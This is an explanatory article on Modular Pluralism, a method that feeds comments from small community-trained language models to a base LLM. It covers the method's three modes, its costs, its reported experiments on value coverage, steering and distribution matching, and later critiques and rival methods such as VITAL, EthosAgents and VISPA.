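# Modular Pluralism: adding community language models to a base language model

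## How the method works

Modular Pluralism is a method for getting a large language model (LLM) to reflect the values of more than one community. It combines a general-purpose model, the base LLM, with a pool of much smaller community language models (community LMs), each of which has had extra training on text from one community. When a user asks a question, the community LMs write comments on it, and the base LLM writes the final answer with those comments in its prompt. Feng, Sorensen and colleagues introduced the method in *Modular Pluralism* (2024) and presented it that November at EMNLP, a large conference on language processing.

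### The averaging problem

Developers usually finish an LLM by training it on human preferences. In the best-known procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and further training pushes the LLM toward answers with high predicted ratings. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, object that this fits the LLM to an "average" preference and treats disagreement between people as noise. Suppose 60 of 100 raters prefer a blunt answer to a moral question and 40 prefer a cautious one. The second model gives each answer a single score, and the blunt answer scores higher. An LLM trained hard enough on that score will give the blunt answer almost every time, even to people who prefer the cautious one.

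Their evidence comes from comparing models before such training (unaligned) and after it (aligned). They used multiple-choice questions from international opinion surveys and measured the Jensen–Shannon distance between a model's answer probabilities and the distribution of answers in a country, which is zero when the two are identical. For the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the distance from American answers rose from 0.37 before alignment training to 0.53 after it. For Gemma 7B and Japanese answers, it rose from 0.33 to 0.51. Every model they tested moved further from the survey answers, some only slightly. The only improvement was on a personality questionnaire, for a pair of GPT-3 models that may not be the same model before and after alignment training.

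More recently, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, also studied 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and found that their preferences varied substantially more than the responses of 21 leading LLMs. But Lake and colleagues (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that much of the apparent loss of diversity comes from alignment training removing irrelevant and unhelpful material and combining into one long response the points that an unaligned model would spread over several. If they are right, averaging is a serious problem when the model has to pick one short answer, but a milder one when it can write a paragraph.

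A developer whose model serves some community badly can gather new data and retrain it, but this is expensive. Outsiders cannot retrain a closed commercial model because they have only black-box access, meaning they can see its outputs but not its internal parameters. Feng and colleagues therefore leave the base LLM unchanged and supply the missing views from outside it.

### Three kinds of pluralism

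"Pluralistic" could mean several things here, and Sorensen and colleagues give three definitions. Modular Pluralism has a separate mode for each.

Overton pluralism is named after the Overton window, a political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer y to a question x is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. The window W(x) is the set of all reasonable answers, and a model M is Overton-pluralistic if it presents the whole set, so that M(x) = W(x). It can do this in a single response that combines all the answers.

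Steerable pluralism requires the model's answer M(x, a) to be consistent with a specified attribute a or follow from it. The attribute may be a value, a school of thought or a group of people. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of how LLMs apply the policies of different organizations, emphasizes faithfulness, which requires the model to adopt the perspective rather than just imitate its typical verdicts.

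Distributional pluralism needs a reference population G. The model should be as likely to give any answer y as the members of G are.

Feng and colleagues illustrate all three kinds of answer with the question of whether taking down 4chan, an anonymous message board with a reputation for harassment and extremism, is justified. An Overton answer would include the possibility that closing the board might prevent harm, along with free speech, the rights of private platforms and the chance that a ban makes things worse. A steerable answer, for a user who ranks preventing harm above everything else, would describe the closure as a positive step and give that user's reasons. For a distributional answer, if 53 percent of the chosen population would say yes, the model should give "yes" a probability of 0.53.

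Sorensen and colleagues describe how each definition can fail. If the Overton window is drawn badly, the model gives false balance, and if a group is defined too broadly, steering stereotypes its members. A distributional model will repeat a harmful opinion as often as people hold it, and someone has to choose which people to count. The researchers also note that one model may be unable to satisfy all three definitions, since covering every reasonable view can conflict with answering in proportion to opinion. The review *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) still uses these definitions to sort the methods in this area.

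### Making the community LMs

The plug-in design began as a way to supply facts. *Knowledge Card* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) trained 25 small models on different subjects and sources to write background documents for a closed LLM. In one version, all the small models wrote documents, which were then filtered for relevance, length and factual accuracy. In the other, the LLM first decided whether it needed help, and if it did, a single small model whose description matched the need wrote for it. Adding a model trained on news of the 2022 US midterm elections let the LLM answer questions about events later than its training data. In Modular Pluralism, the small models represent communities instead of subjects. It has no counterpart to the fact-checking filter, so the base LLM receives the community LMs' claims without a check for accuracy.

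Each community LM starts as Mistral-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with 7 billion parameters that can already follow instructions. *Modular Pluralism* gives the version as 0.2 in the main text and 0.1 in the appendix, so it is unclear which was used. Feng and colleagues write the training step as c_i = NLL(c | D_i), where c is the starting model, D_i is the text of community i, and NLL is negative log-likelihood, the standard training loss for language models. Training lowers this loss by raising the probability that the model gives to each next token (a word or piece of a word) in the community's text. The community LM thus learns to continue text as its sources would, without community members rating its output.

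Adjusting all 7 billion parameters six times over would be wasteful, and the team used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, instead. *LoRA* (2021) proposed freezing a model's existing weight matrices and training only a small correction to each. If W₀ is a frozen matrix, the adapted model uses

W = W₀ + BA,

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives typical sizes, from which the saving is easy to work out. A full matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 has about 16.8 million entries. With an inner dimension of 8, B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. The six community LMs are thus one Mistral model with six small sets of corrections.

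The training was light in other ways. The team made one pass (one epoch) through each corpus, in blocks of 128 tokens and batches of 64. The learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, was 1e-6. This is low for LoRA, where rates around 1e-4 are common.

The text came from six corpora of about equal size that Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) had built for an earlier paper, *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*: left, center and right, each from news and from the discussion site Reddit. They sorted the news by the ratings of AllSides, a website that classifies media outlets by political leaning, and took the left and right Reddit forums from existing lists. Their "center" Reddit corpus comes from forums that are not about politics, rather than from political moderates. They also removed all text that a hate-speech classifier flagged, so the corpora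 deliberately leave out the angriest writing from each community.

That project also tested how much such text changes a model. Feng, Park and colleagues trained two older models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on the six corpora and gave them a political questionnaire scored from −10 to 10 on each axis. Left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score on social issues from 2.97 to −3.03, toward the liberal side, but most of the other shifts were relatively small. These results may not carry over to Mistral, a different and much larger model, but they are a reason not to assume that the six community LMs differ greatly from one another.

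### The three modes

In all three modes, the user's question q first goes to the community LMs, and each returns a comment, m_i = c_i(q), of at most 512 tokens.

In the Overton mode the system joins all the comments together, adds the question and hands the result to the base LLM:

response = LLM(q | {m_1, …, m_k}).

The base LLM receives the instruction "Please comment on a given situation with the help of the following passages" and acts as a summarizer of several documents. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), which presents a rival approach, describes an additional summary model at this step, but in the original design the base LLM does the summarizing. The instruction does not require the base LLM to give the passages equal space or preserve their disagreements, and the base LLM can drop points and add its own.

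The appendix of *Modular Pluralism* prints a full run on the 4chan question. One community LM generates a comment stressing that the board is private property and its owners decide. Another comment covers the 2016 election and the "Pizzagate" conspiracy theory. A third describes taking the forum down as impossible, then explains how a hosting company could do it. The fourth model's comment weighs a safer internet against censorship and adds that a ban could backfire by pushing users to "more secret and hidden places". The base LLM's final answer keeps free speech, censorship and the discretion of private platforms. It also keeps the fourth model's warning, reworded as a risk of driving harmful content to less regulated parts of the internet. It omits the election and the sixth model's remark that people had used 4chan to organize help after natural disasters. It adds worries about inconsistent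 moderation and growing polarization, which no comment raised.

The example shows that a point from one small model can reach the user. It does not include the base LLM's unaided answer, so it is unclear whether the base LLM would have made the point anyway. The comments are also less partisan than the models' training might suggest. Several individually argue both sides, and because the example numbers the six models without identifying their training corpora, a reader would struggle to tell which one was trained on right-wing news.

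The steerable mode takes two steps. First the base LLM sees all the comments and answers the question "Which of the following comments best reflect" the attribute a:

m = select({m_1, …, m_k} | LLM, q, a).

The base LLM then writes its answer from the chosen comment, response = LLM(q | m, a). If asked for the standpoint of free speech, it might choose the third model's comment on 4chan, which describes a takedown as a violation of democratic principles, though it would presumably choose a different comment for the prevention of harm. This choice is the method's weak point, because a base LLM with a poor idea of what a group believes must still judge which comment sounds most like that group. It can also choose only from the comments the pool has produced. With the default pool, a request for a Buddhist perspective gets the closest comment from models trained on American political text.

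In the distributional mode the comments stay apart. The base LLM answers the question once for each comment, and each time the system records the probabilities it gives to the possible answers, d_i = LLM(q | m_i). It then takes a weighted average:

d = Σ w_i d_i, with the weights w_i adding up to 1.

Suppose the base LLM gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 when given comments from each of three communities in turn. With equal weights, the combined probability is (0.9 + 0.5 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.53. If the communities make up 50, 20 and 30 percent of the population and are weighted by those shares, it is 0.45 + 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.61. Feng and colleagues suggest weighting by population shares, such as the shares of registered Democrats, Republicans and independents in the United States, but use equal weights by default.

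The mode can help an overconfident aligned model because it averages the results of several runs. Such a model may give "yes" a probability of 0.99 after two comments and 0.02 after the third, and the average is a moderate 0.67 although no single run was moderate. But a weighted average cannot leave the range of its inputs, so in the first example no choice of weights gets "yes" above 0.9 or below 0.2, whatever the population thinks. The d_i are the base LLM's probabilities when given one comment, not the community LMs' own votes, so a comment that argues both sides may change them little.

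### Black-box access and cost

Feng and colleagues present the method as suited to black-box LLMs. This is true of the Overton and steerable modes, which need only text in and text out. The distributional mode also needs token probabilities, which commercial providers return, if at all, as "logprobs" (logarithms of the probabilities). Feng and colleagues state that they assume access to these probabilities. That assumption was reasonable for some commercial models at the time but has since become harder to meet.

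The evidence for 2026 is patchy because it comes mostly from developers' posts on the companies' own forums, but it is consistent. On OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, do not support logprobs. *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* says this has been true since o1-preview, the first of these models. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer got probabilities from those two models by switching reasoning off, but lost them again when requiring answers in a fixed format. In *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, the older GPT-4.1 nano, which does not reason this way, returned the 20 most likely tokens on request. A Google customer reports a similar pattern in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, getting logprobs from Gemini 2.5 Flash but not from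 Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash.

A user of a closed reasoning model could estimate the probabilities by asking the same question many times and counting the answers. With 100 tries for each of six comments, or 600 calls per survey question, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points on each d_i and about 2 points on their equal-weight average. Counting is arguably the better measure for these models anyway, because once a model has reasoned its way to an answer, the probability of the final token is a poor guide to how often it would reach that answer.

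| Mode | Community LM runs | Base LLM runs | Needed from the base LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overton | 6 | 1 | text |
| Steerable | 6 | 2 | text |
| Distributional | 6 | 6 | token probabilities |

The number of runs also matters for the claim that the method adds little computation. Feng and colleagues estimate that six community LMs add 10.4 percent to the computation of a model like GPT-4. GPT-4's size is secret, so they use the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 instead ((6 × 7)/405 = 0.104). For steering they give only 7/405, or 1.7 percent, because the system calls just the best-fitting community LM. This contradicts their own definition of the mode, in which the base LLM chooses between the community LMs' comments, so all six models have to run first. The lower figure would fit a design that picks a community LM from its description, as one of the paper's baselines does.

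Both figures leave out the base LLM's own extra work, which is the larger part of the added computation. Computation grows roughly with a model's parameters times the tokens it reads or writes. If each comment and the final answer are 512 tokens long, writing the six comments takes 10.4 percent as much computation as writing the answer. But in the Overton mode the base LLM must also read 6 × 512 = 3,072 tokens of comments, which takes about six times as much computation as writing the answer. The bill grows by a smaller proportion, because a model can read a prompt in parallel and providers charge less for input than for output, but it still grows by much more than a tenth. In the distributional mode the base LLM runs six times instead of once, each time reading a comment as well as the question, though each run only has to produce an answer option.

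The estimate also depends on the base LLM being very large. With the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, one of the two main models in the paper's experiments, the same division gives (6 × 7)/13, or about 3.2, so running all six community LMs takes more than three times as much computation per token as running the base model.

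## The authors' own experiments

Feng and colleagues tested the method with six base LLMs from 2023 and 2024: Llama 2 in three sizes (7, 13 and 70 billion parameters), Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and ChatGPT. They ran an aligned and an unaligned version of each. All of these models are far behind current ones. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists shutdown dates of September 28, 2026 for davinci-002, which served as the unaligned ChatGPT, and October 23 for gpt-3.5-turbo, the aligned one. Outside researchers can no longer rerun the ChatGPT experiments, though they can still rerun those with Llama and Gemma.

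The team compared Modular Pluralism with three baselines. In the vanilla baseline, the base LLM answers alone. The prompting baseline adds an instruction to reflect "diverse values and perspectives". In the mixture-of-experts baseline, the base LLM reads a description of each community LM, picks one, and answers with the help of that model's comment. The team did not include a baseline that uses six comments from the original Mistral model, without any community training. This would show whether the gains come from the community training or just from having a second model write six comments.

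### Covering more values

To score Overton answers automatically, the team needed a list of the values that a good answer should mention. In *Value Kaleidoscope*, Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had collected 31,000 situations written by people and used GPT-4 to list the values, rights and duties that bear on each. There are about seven entries per situation, each with a short explanation. For a lie that protects a friend's feelings, one entry is honesty, because someone who values honesty may prefer to tell the truth even if it hurts.

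The judge is an entailment model, a classifier that takes two texts and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It compares each sentence s_i of the answer with the explanation e of a listed value:

covered(e) = max_i 1[NLI(s_i, e) = entailment],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. One matching sentence is enough. Value coverage is the share of listed values that pass, averaged over 3,132 situations. An extra sentence can raise this score but never lower it, which favors long answers.

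*Modular Pluralism* reports an average relative improvement of 68.5 percent but doesn't state which comparisons the average includes. Aligned Llama 2 13B covered 17.1 percent of the listed values alone and 29.4 percent with the community LMs. The best result came from aligned Llama 3 8B, which rose from 21.3 to 38.8 percent with the community LMs, compared with 31.1 percent from prompting alone. The best system therefore still missed about three in five of the listed values, at least according to this judge.

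The scores depend heavily on the entailment model used as the judge. The first judge came from research on fact checking, and Feng and colleagues repeated the ChatGPT test with a second one. Aligned ChatGPT with the community LMs scored 29.0 percent with the first judge and 54.9 percent with the second. It still beat the aligned baselines, none of which scored above 27.3 percent with the second judge. The aligned version also did better than the unaligned version with the first judge, and they attribute this to its greater skill at following instructions. But the unaligned version did better with the second judge, 64.5 percent to 54.9 percent, so the aligned version's advantage may not be real.

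The list of values may be incomplete. All three annotators rated 91 percent of a sample of its entries as good, and when the researchers asked crowdworkers for missing values, they got suggestions only 0.35 percent of the time. These results are reassuring about the quality of the entries, but the crowdworkers may have failed to think of values that were missing. Many entries also overlap. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* reworked the same data and found that only 48 percent of the samples were free of redundant perspectives before cleaning, so one sentence may count as covering several values that are versions of the same one.

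Feng and colleagues also ran a direct comparison. Five annotators looked at 100 pairs of ChatGPT answers, one from Modular Pluralism and one from a baseline, and chose the one that better reflected pluralistic values, with ties allowed. GPT-4 did the same for 600 pairs. The annotators and GPT-4 both preferred Modular Pluralism to every baseline. Prompting came closest, but the margin is unclear because the text gives 45.8 percent for people and 16.5 percent for GPT-4, while the figure caption reverses them. Agreement among the annotators, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.47, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement. If the 100 pairs were split evenly between the baselines, each human comparison used only about 33 pairs. This evidence is thin, but it does not depend on the entailment models or on GPT-4's list.

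### From comments to answers

The team also tested whether the community LMs' views reached the user, since a higher score does not show this. They used entailment again, this time to check whether each comment implied at least one sentence of the final answer. On average, 51.2 percent of comments did. The rate was higher for models trained on Reddit than for those trained on news (57.7 against 44.7 percent). The team guesses that this is because Reddit text contains more unusual views. They found no significant bias for or against left- or right-leaning models.

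In the final answers, 33.8 percent of the sentences did not follow from any comment. In one example from the paper, about putting an injured animal out of its misery, the base LLM added that all living creatures have a right to live and that people should not decide when an animal's life ends.

Feng and colleagues read these figures as moderate coverage with useful additions by the base LLM. Coverage may be weaker than that, because a comment of several hundred words passes if a single sentence of the answer follows from it, and about half of the comments failed even this test. Even when a comment passes, the base LLM might have made the same point without it, as in the 4chan example. The 33.8 percent is probably too high as a measure of the base LLM's own ideas, though, since a sentence that merges points from two comments may follow from neither alone.

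The added material is a problem for value coverage as a measure. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works in this area, argue that researchers should pair coverage with validity. If H is the set of views that people actually support and M the set that the model presents, then

coverage = |M ∩ H| / |H| and validity = |M ∩ H| / |M|.

Suppose H has seven views, and an answer presents four, three of them in H. Its coverage is 43 percent and its validity 75 percent. If the model adds eight more views, only one of them in H, coverage rises to 57 percent and validity falls to 33 percent. This would count as an improvement on a test that measures only coverage. The *Modular Pluralism* experiments measure only coverage, and they use GPT-4's list as H. Validity can't be computed from the same list, because a view missing from its seven entries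 may still be common, so measuring validity would require asking people.

A single percentage also does not show which values a system leaves out. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) points out that studies of this kind do not discuss which topics fall outside a model's Overton window. A system that always left out religious duties could score as well as one that left out values at random.

### Steering toward values and groups

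The first steering test again uses GPT-4's value lists. For each of 21,840 pairs of a situation and a value, the base LLM must decide whether the value supports the action, opposes it or could do either. GPT-4's own labels count as the correct answers, and all three annotators agreed with 87 percent of them. The most informative score is balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for the three labels, because a model that always gives the same answer gets only 33.3 percent.

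Aligned ChatGPT scored 68.7 percent with the community LMs, compared with 55.5 with prompting and 53.9 alone. Aligned Llama 2 13B rose from 33.0 to 56.0. Its starting score is no better than it would get by giving the same answer every time, and its other scores suggest that it nearly did so, so part of the gain comes from correcting that failure.

For ChatGPT, the benefit depends on the "either" cases. Without them, its plain accuracy was nearly the same with the community LMs (85.5 percent) as with prompting (85.1 percent), though its balanced accuracy was still higher with the community LMs, at 85.7 percent to 82.1. Comments that argue both sides, as several did in the 4chan example, may make a base LLM more likely to answer "either". That would be a real improvement on this test, but not quite the same as adopting a perspective.

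The second test uses OpinionQA, a collection of US survey questions with answers broken down by groups such as party, religion and income. It measures how often the base LLM's most probable answer matches the most common answer in a named group. Aligned ChatGPT scored 56.4 percent with Modular Pluralism and 53.1 percent alone. Aligned Llama 2 13B scored 50.8 percent with the method and 45.6 percent with prompting, its best baseline. Steering by political party improved most, with an average relative gain of 12.8 percent, which makes sense because the community LMs were trained on political text.

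But the comparison is complicated by the appendix, which lists the sentence telling the model which group it belongs to only for Modular Pluralism and the prompting baseline. The vanilla model was apparently not told which group to imitate, yet vanilla ChatGPT still beat the prompting baseline, 53.1 to 48.9. A model can do well on this test without steering when the groups share a most common answer. The test also ignores minorities within a group, since only the most common answer counts.

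### Matching distributions

The distributional tests use the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's answer probabilities P and a target Q:

d(P, Q) = √(½ KL(P‖R) + ½ KL(Q‖R)), with R = ½(P + Q),

where KL(P‖R) = Σ P ln(P/R) measures how badly R describes P. With natural logarithms the distance is at most about 0.83, when the distributions have no overlap.

One set of targets comes from MoralChoice, a dataset that *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced to study what models choose in moral situations. It has 687 clear cases, such as whether to slow down for a pedestrian, and 680 dilemmas, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother die. GPT-4 drafted the clear cases, and the researchers kept those in which at least two of three annotators found one action clearly better. They wrote 100 of the dilemmas by hand, had an older OpenAI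 model produce more, and reviewed the results. Feng and colleagues set the target at (1, 0) for every clear case and (0.5, 0.5) for every dilemma.

The 50–50 target is not based on an opinion survey. If 80 percent of a population would refuse to help the mother die, distributional pluralism requires the model to give refusal a probability of 0.8, which this test would penalize. MoralChoice therefore measures whether a model is certain or uncertain in the right cases, which is useful to know but different from distributional pluralism.

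On average, the method's distance was 16.1 percent lower than the strongest baseline's. Aligned models tend to do well on clear cases and badly on dilemmas, and the method makes them slightly worse on clear cases and somewhat better on dilemmas. For aligned Llama 3 8B, the distance rose from 0.012 to 0.024 on clear cases and fell from 0.393 to 0.329 on dilemmas.

A model that always answered 50–50 would have a distance of 0 on the dilemmas and 0.464 on the clear cases, or about 0.23 overall. Adding the community LMs brought the three aligned Llama 2 models from very poor scores to between 0.22 and 0.25, roughly level with that 50–50 baseline. Their errors were spread differently, though. The 7B model, for example, scored 0.209 on clear cases and 0.229 on dilemmas. Aligned ChatGPT scored 0.153, clearly better than the baseline.

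GlobalOpinionQA is a better test of distributional pluralism because its targets are real survey results. Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, drew its 2,556 questions from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and the World Values Survey. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, their preference-trained model gave the economy a probability of 1.35 percent, while 41 percent of Americans and 83 percent of Russians chose it. Naming a country did not reliably bring the model closer to that country's answers. When asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model put 73.9 percent on "morally unacceptable", which about 31 percent of Russians chose.

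Feng and colleagues sampled 28,763 items from this collection, presumably question–country pairs, and report that the method reduced distance by 14.9 percent on average. For aligned ChatGPT the distance fell from 0.435 to 0.316, compared with 0.390 for prompting. For the unaligned version it fell from 0.360 to 0.274. The method narrowed the gap between the two versions, but with the community LMs the unaligned version was still closer to the surveys.

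The gains were largest for the United States (25.8 percent) and smallest for Nigeria (9.3 percent). For unaligned Llama 2 13B, the distance from Nigerian answers grew from 0.274 to 0.296. The team blames the Western news and Reddit text for this and tried adding community LMs for other cultures. The weights may also be part of the problem, since each community LM had a weight of one sixth for every country. Wu and Bodhwani note that with equal weights, a designer who splits one perspective into two components increases its influence, although nobody's opinion has changed.

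### How much is just flatter probabilities?

The distributional mode averages answer probabilities, which flattens them. The usual measure of flatness is entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, and the entropy of an average is never lower than the average of the entropies. For an aligned model, this flattening should bring the probabilities closer to most survey results even if the comments contain no information about any community.

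Suppose 40 percent of a population would say yes, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.99. The distance between the two distributions is 0.50. If the model's probability drops to 0.70, the distance falls by more than half, to 0.21, even though the model still gives the minority answer the higher probability.

Aligned ChatGPT's distributions flattened on this scale, with entropy rising from 0.40 alone to 0.47 with prompting and 0.71 with Modular Pluralism. Feng and colleagues accept that aggregating distributions causes the rise and present it as a useful curb on overconfidence. They cite the unaligned version, whose entropy hardly changed (1.07 alone, 1.06 with the method), as evidence that the method steers the model successfully rather than "increasing entropy as a shortcut".

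This is a fairly good reply for unaligned models. Unaligned ChatGPT moved much closer to the surveys in GlobalOpinionQA, and a general flattening does not seem to explain it. However, the team measured entropy on OpinionQA, which neither distributional test used, so the argument assumes that the pattern carries over. It also doesn't explain the results for aligned models, which are the ones people use. A direct control would flatten the vanilla model's probabilities until their entropy matches that of Modular Pluralism, then compare the distances. Without that control, it is unclear how much of aligned ChatGPT's improvement from 0.435 to 0.316 comes from the communities. Wu and Bodhwani make the general point that high entropy can reflect genuine disagreement or unsupported uncertainty.

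### Model size and the failures

The three sizes of Llama 2 allow a comparison within one model family. The table shows each aligned model alone and then with the community LMs. Higher is better in the first two columns of scores and lower in the last two. The team tested the 70B model on only a fifth of the data.

| Base LLM | Value coverage (%) | Value steering, accuracy (%) | MoralChoice distance | GlobalOpinionQA distance |
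|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 16.8 → 15.0 | 37.2 → 48.3 | 0.438 → 0.219 | 0.328 → 0.299 |
| Llama 2 13B | 17.1 → 29.4 | 21.0 → 52.2 | 0.345 → 0.238 | 0.322 → 0.286 |
| Llama 2 70B | 19.3 → 36.3 | 30.5 → 63.8 | 0.431 → 0.250 | 0.359 → 0.292 |

Larger models mostly gained more, except on MoralChoice. This fits the design, because a stronger base LLM should be better at summarizing the comments and choosing between them. It also suggests that the method might work better with today's models than with the ones tested, although stronger base models may benefit less from a 7-billion-parameter model's help.

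Coverage fell for the smallest model, the aligned Llama 2 7B. The failure may be specific to that model, since two other 7B models improved when given six long comments. The unaligned Llama 2 7B rose from 20.1 to 26.2 percent, and the aligned Gemma 7B from 26.5 to 37.6 percent. The aligned Llama 2 7B also did worse with prompting and with a single comment than it did alone.

Unaligned Gemma 7B is the other clear exception. Its three-way accuracy on value steering fell from 43.3 to 39.8 percent, and its MoralChoice distance rose from 0.167 to 0.202. (The prompting baseline's printed overall distance, 0.1045, must be an error, because it is lower than both scores it combines.) Aligned Gemma improved on both tests, which supports the team's view that the base LLM needs to be good at following instructions.

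## Tests and rival methods from other groups

At least four later papers compare Modular Pluralism with other methods. Three share two authors, Anudeex Shetty and Usman Naseem, and reuse some of each other's results, so they are best counted as evidence from one group. The fourth comes from researchers at University College London and the University of Basel.

### Health questions

In *VITAL*, Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues (2025) tested the original community LMs on 18,846 health items. They took most of the items from collections that Feng and colleagues had also used, such as Value Kaleidoscope and OpinionQA, and used a language model to pick out the ones about health. Annotators checked a tenth of the items and agreed that 80 percent were about health, but doubted some, such as "Spanking my children". The eight base LLMs were the six from the original experiments and two of Alibaba's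 Qwen2.5 models.

Modular Pluralism did badly on value coverage. Aligned ChatGPT covered 18.1 percent of the listed values with the community LMs, 26.7 percent alone and 32.2 percent with prompting. *VITAL* states in its text that the vanilla baseline (the model alone) and the prompting baseline both beat the method for all eight models, aligned and unaligned. In the paper's table, prompting beat the method for all eight aligned models, but aligned Llama 3 8B scored 24.5 percent with the community LMs and 18.9 percent alone. The method also beat both baselines for the unaligned versions of Llama 3 8B and ChatGPT.

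With the community LMs, aligned Llama 2 13B covered 14.8 percent of the values, about half of the 29.4 percent in the original experiments. Harder questions can't explain the drop, because the model alone covered 19.4 percent, slightly more than the original 17.1 percent. Llama 3 8B shows the same pattern. Either community LMs trained on political news and Reddit add little on health, or something in the setup differed from the original.

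The steering results were also poor for the more capable models. When aligned ChatGPT classified whether a value supports or opposes an action, its accuracy was 65.6 percent alone and 47.0 percent with the community LMs. Qwen2.5 14B fell from 72.1 to 58.2 percent. Llama 2 13B improved from 19.8 to 35.1 percent, but it started below the accuracy of random guessing among the three labels. A base LLM that can already judge how a value applies to a situation may only become less accurate when it relies on a small model's comment.

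The method did better at matching distributions. It brought all eight aligned models closer to the targets on moral scenarios and seven of them closer to opinion poll results. It beat prompting for six of the eight models on the polls and four on the moral scenarios. But on each test, seven of the eight unaligned versions came closer still when asked directly. The method therefore recovers part of what alignment training removed, but a developer with access to the unaligned model could usually do better by using that model alone.

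These results also bear on whether the gains come from flatter probabilities. On the health data, unaligned ChatGPT's entropy rose from 0.98 to 1.60, although Feng and colleagues had replied that it hardly changed. Llama 2 13B had the next largest rise among the unaligned models, from 1.07 to 1.52. Only these two unaligned models moved clearly closer to the polls.

The mixture-of-experts baseline, which uses one comment and no averaging, moved all eight aligned models further from the polls. For ChatGPT, the distance rose from 0.374 to 0.441 with one comment and fell to 0.274 with the average over six. The improvement therefore comes from the averaging. This would be expected if flattening accounted for most of the improvement, but real disagreement between the communities could produce the same pattern.

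### From good comments to thin answers

Shetty and colleagues also scored the community LMs' comments before the base LLM summarized them. Together, the six comments covered 47.8 percent of the listed values, more than any final answer in the benchmark. The aligned base LLMs' answers covered 14.8 to 25.1 percent, so summarizing lost roughly half to two-thirds of the coverage. Shetty and colleagues attribute the loss to weak summarizing and a tendency to favor comments in certain positions in the prompt.

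The loss is probably smaller than measured, because value coverage favors long texts and six comments contain far more sentences than one answer. Some of the missing values were also never in the comments. For the situation "donating a kidney when i have only one", ChatGPT's answer with the community LMs left out autonomy and religious belief, but so did all the comments. The prompted answer covered more values, including religious and cultural beliefs and access to health care, but it was not obviously better advice than the other answer, which mainly told the person to consult a doctor.

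Length affects the comparison between methods too. Aligned ChatGPT wrote 5.2 sentences on average with the community LMs, 9.2 alone and 11.6 with prompting. A summary may also combine several arguments in one sentence, which can make each harder for the entailment model to match. Modular Pluralism answers covered 3.5 percentage points of the values per sentence, against 2.8 for prompting, but this calculation favors short answers because the first few sentences usually cover the most obvious values.

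A fair test would ask every method for the same number of sentences. Without one, it is hard to tell how much of the gap is due to length. Length probably doesn't explain all of it. When annotators and GPT-4 compared 100 pairs of ChatGPT answers, prompting did best against Modular Pluralism with both sets of judgments, followed by the vanilla baseline. People may also favor longer answers, but they don't score them sentence by sentence.

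### Comments without community training

The original experiments lacked a baseline with comments from a Mistral model without community training, and *VITAL* comes close to supplying one. Shetty and colleagues wrote 60 health-related roles, such as a community health worker, and had GPT-4o choose the most relevant ones for each situation. Copies of Mistral-7B then commented in those roles, with no further training. Six copies covered 44.2 percent of the values, nearly as much as the six community LMs, and ten covered 49.4 percent.

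This suggests that community training adds little to coverage, and that most of the benefit comes from asking for several different comments. Consistent with this, coverage rose by at most 2.5 points when the team replaced the political community LMs with ones that Feng and colleagues had trained on text from five continents.

The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4o fitted the roles to each situation, while the six community LMs were the same every time, and because the scores are for the comments rather than the final answers. Coverage also doesn't measure whether a comment resembles what members of a community would say, which was the purpose of the training.

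*Pluralistic Alignment for Healthcare* (Zhong, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a complete method, EthosAgents. For each situation, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 generates six personas, each with a core value, an ethical framework, a right or duty, an emotion and a role. One example is a "Public Health Steward" who values collective wellbeing and reasons as a utilitarian. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model writes a comment for each persona, and the base LLM uses these comments the same way it would use comments from community LMs.

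Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *VISPA*, produce the comments by changing a model's internal state. Their system has a pool of 31 values and uses an entailment model to choose the six most relevant to the question. For each value V, it adds a vector to the hidden state h (the numbers that the model computes at each layer) while the model writes:

ĥ = h + λv.

The vector v is the direction that separates texts expressing V from texts about the same situation that reject it, and λ sets how strongly to push in that direction. The model that writes the comments must be open, but the base LLM can still be closed.

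The table shows the value coverage of aligned models on the health data, in percent. The three papers used the same situations and the same kind of judge.

| Base LLM | Alone | Prompting | Community LMs | Personas | VISPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 15.4 | 23.1 | 35.9 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.6 | 40.6 | 22.2 | 30.2 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.4 | 34.4 | 22.3 | 44.3 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18.9 | 27.4 | 24.5 | 25.4 | 30.7 |
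| Llama 2 13B | 19.4 | 33.0 | 14.8 | 22.3 | 35.3 |
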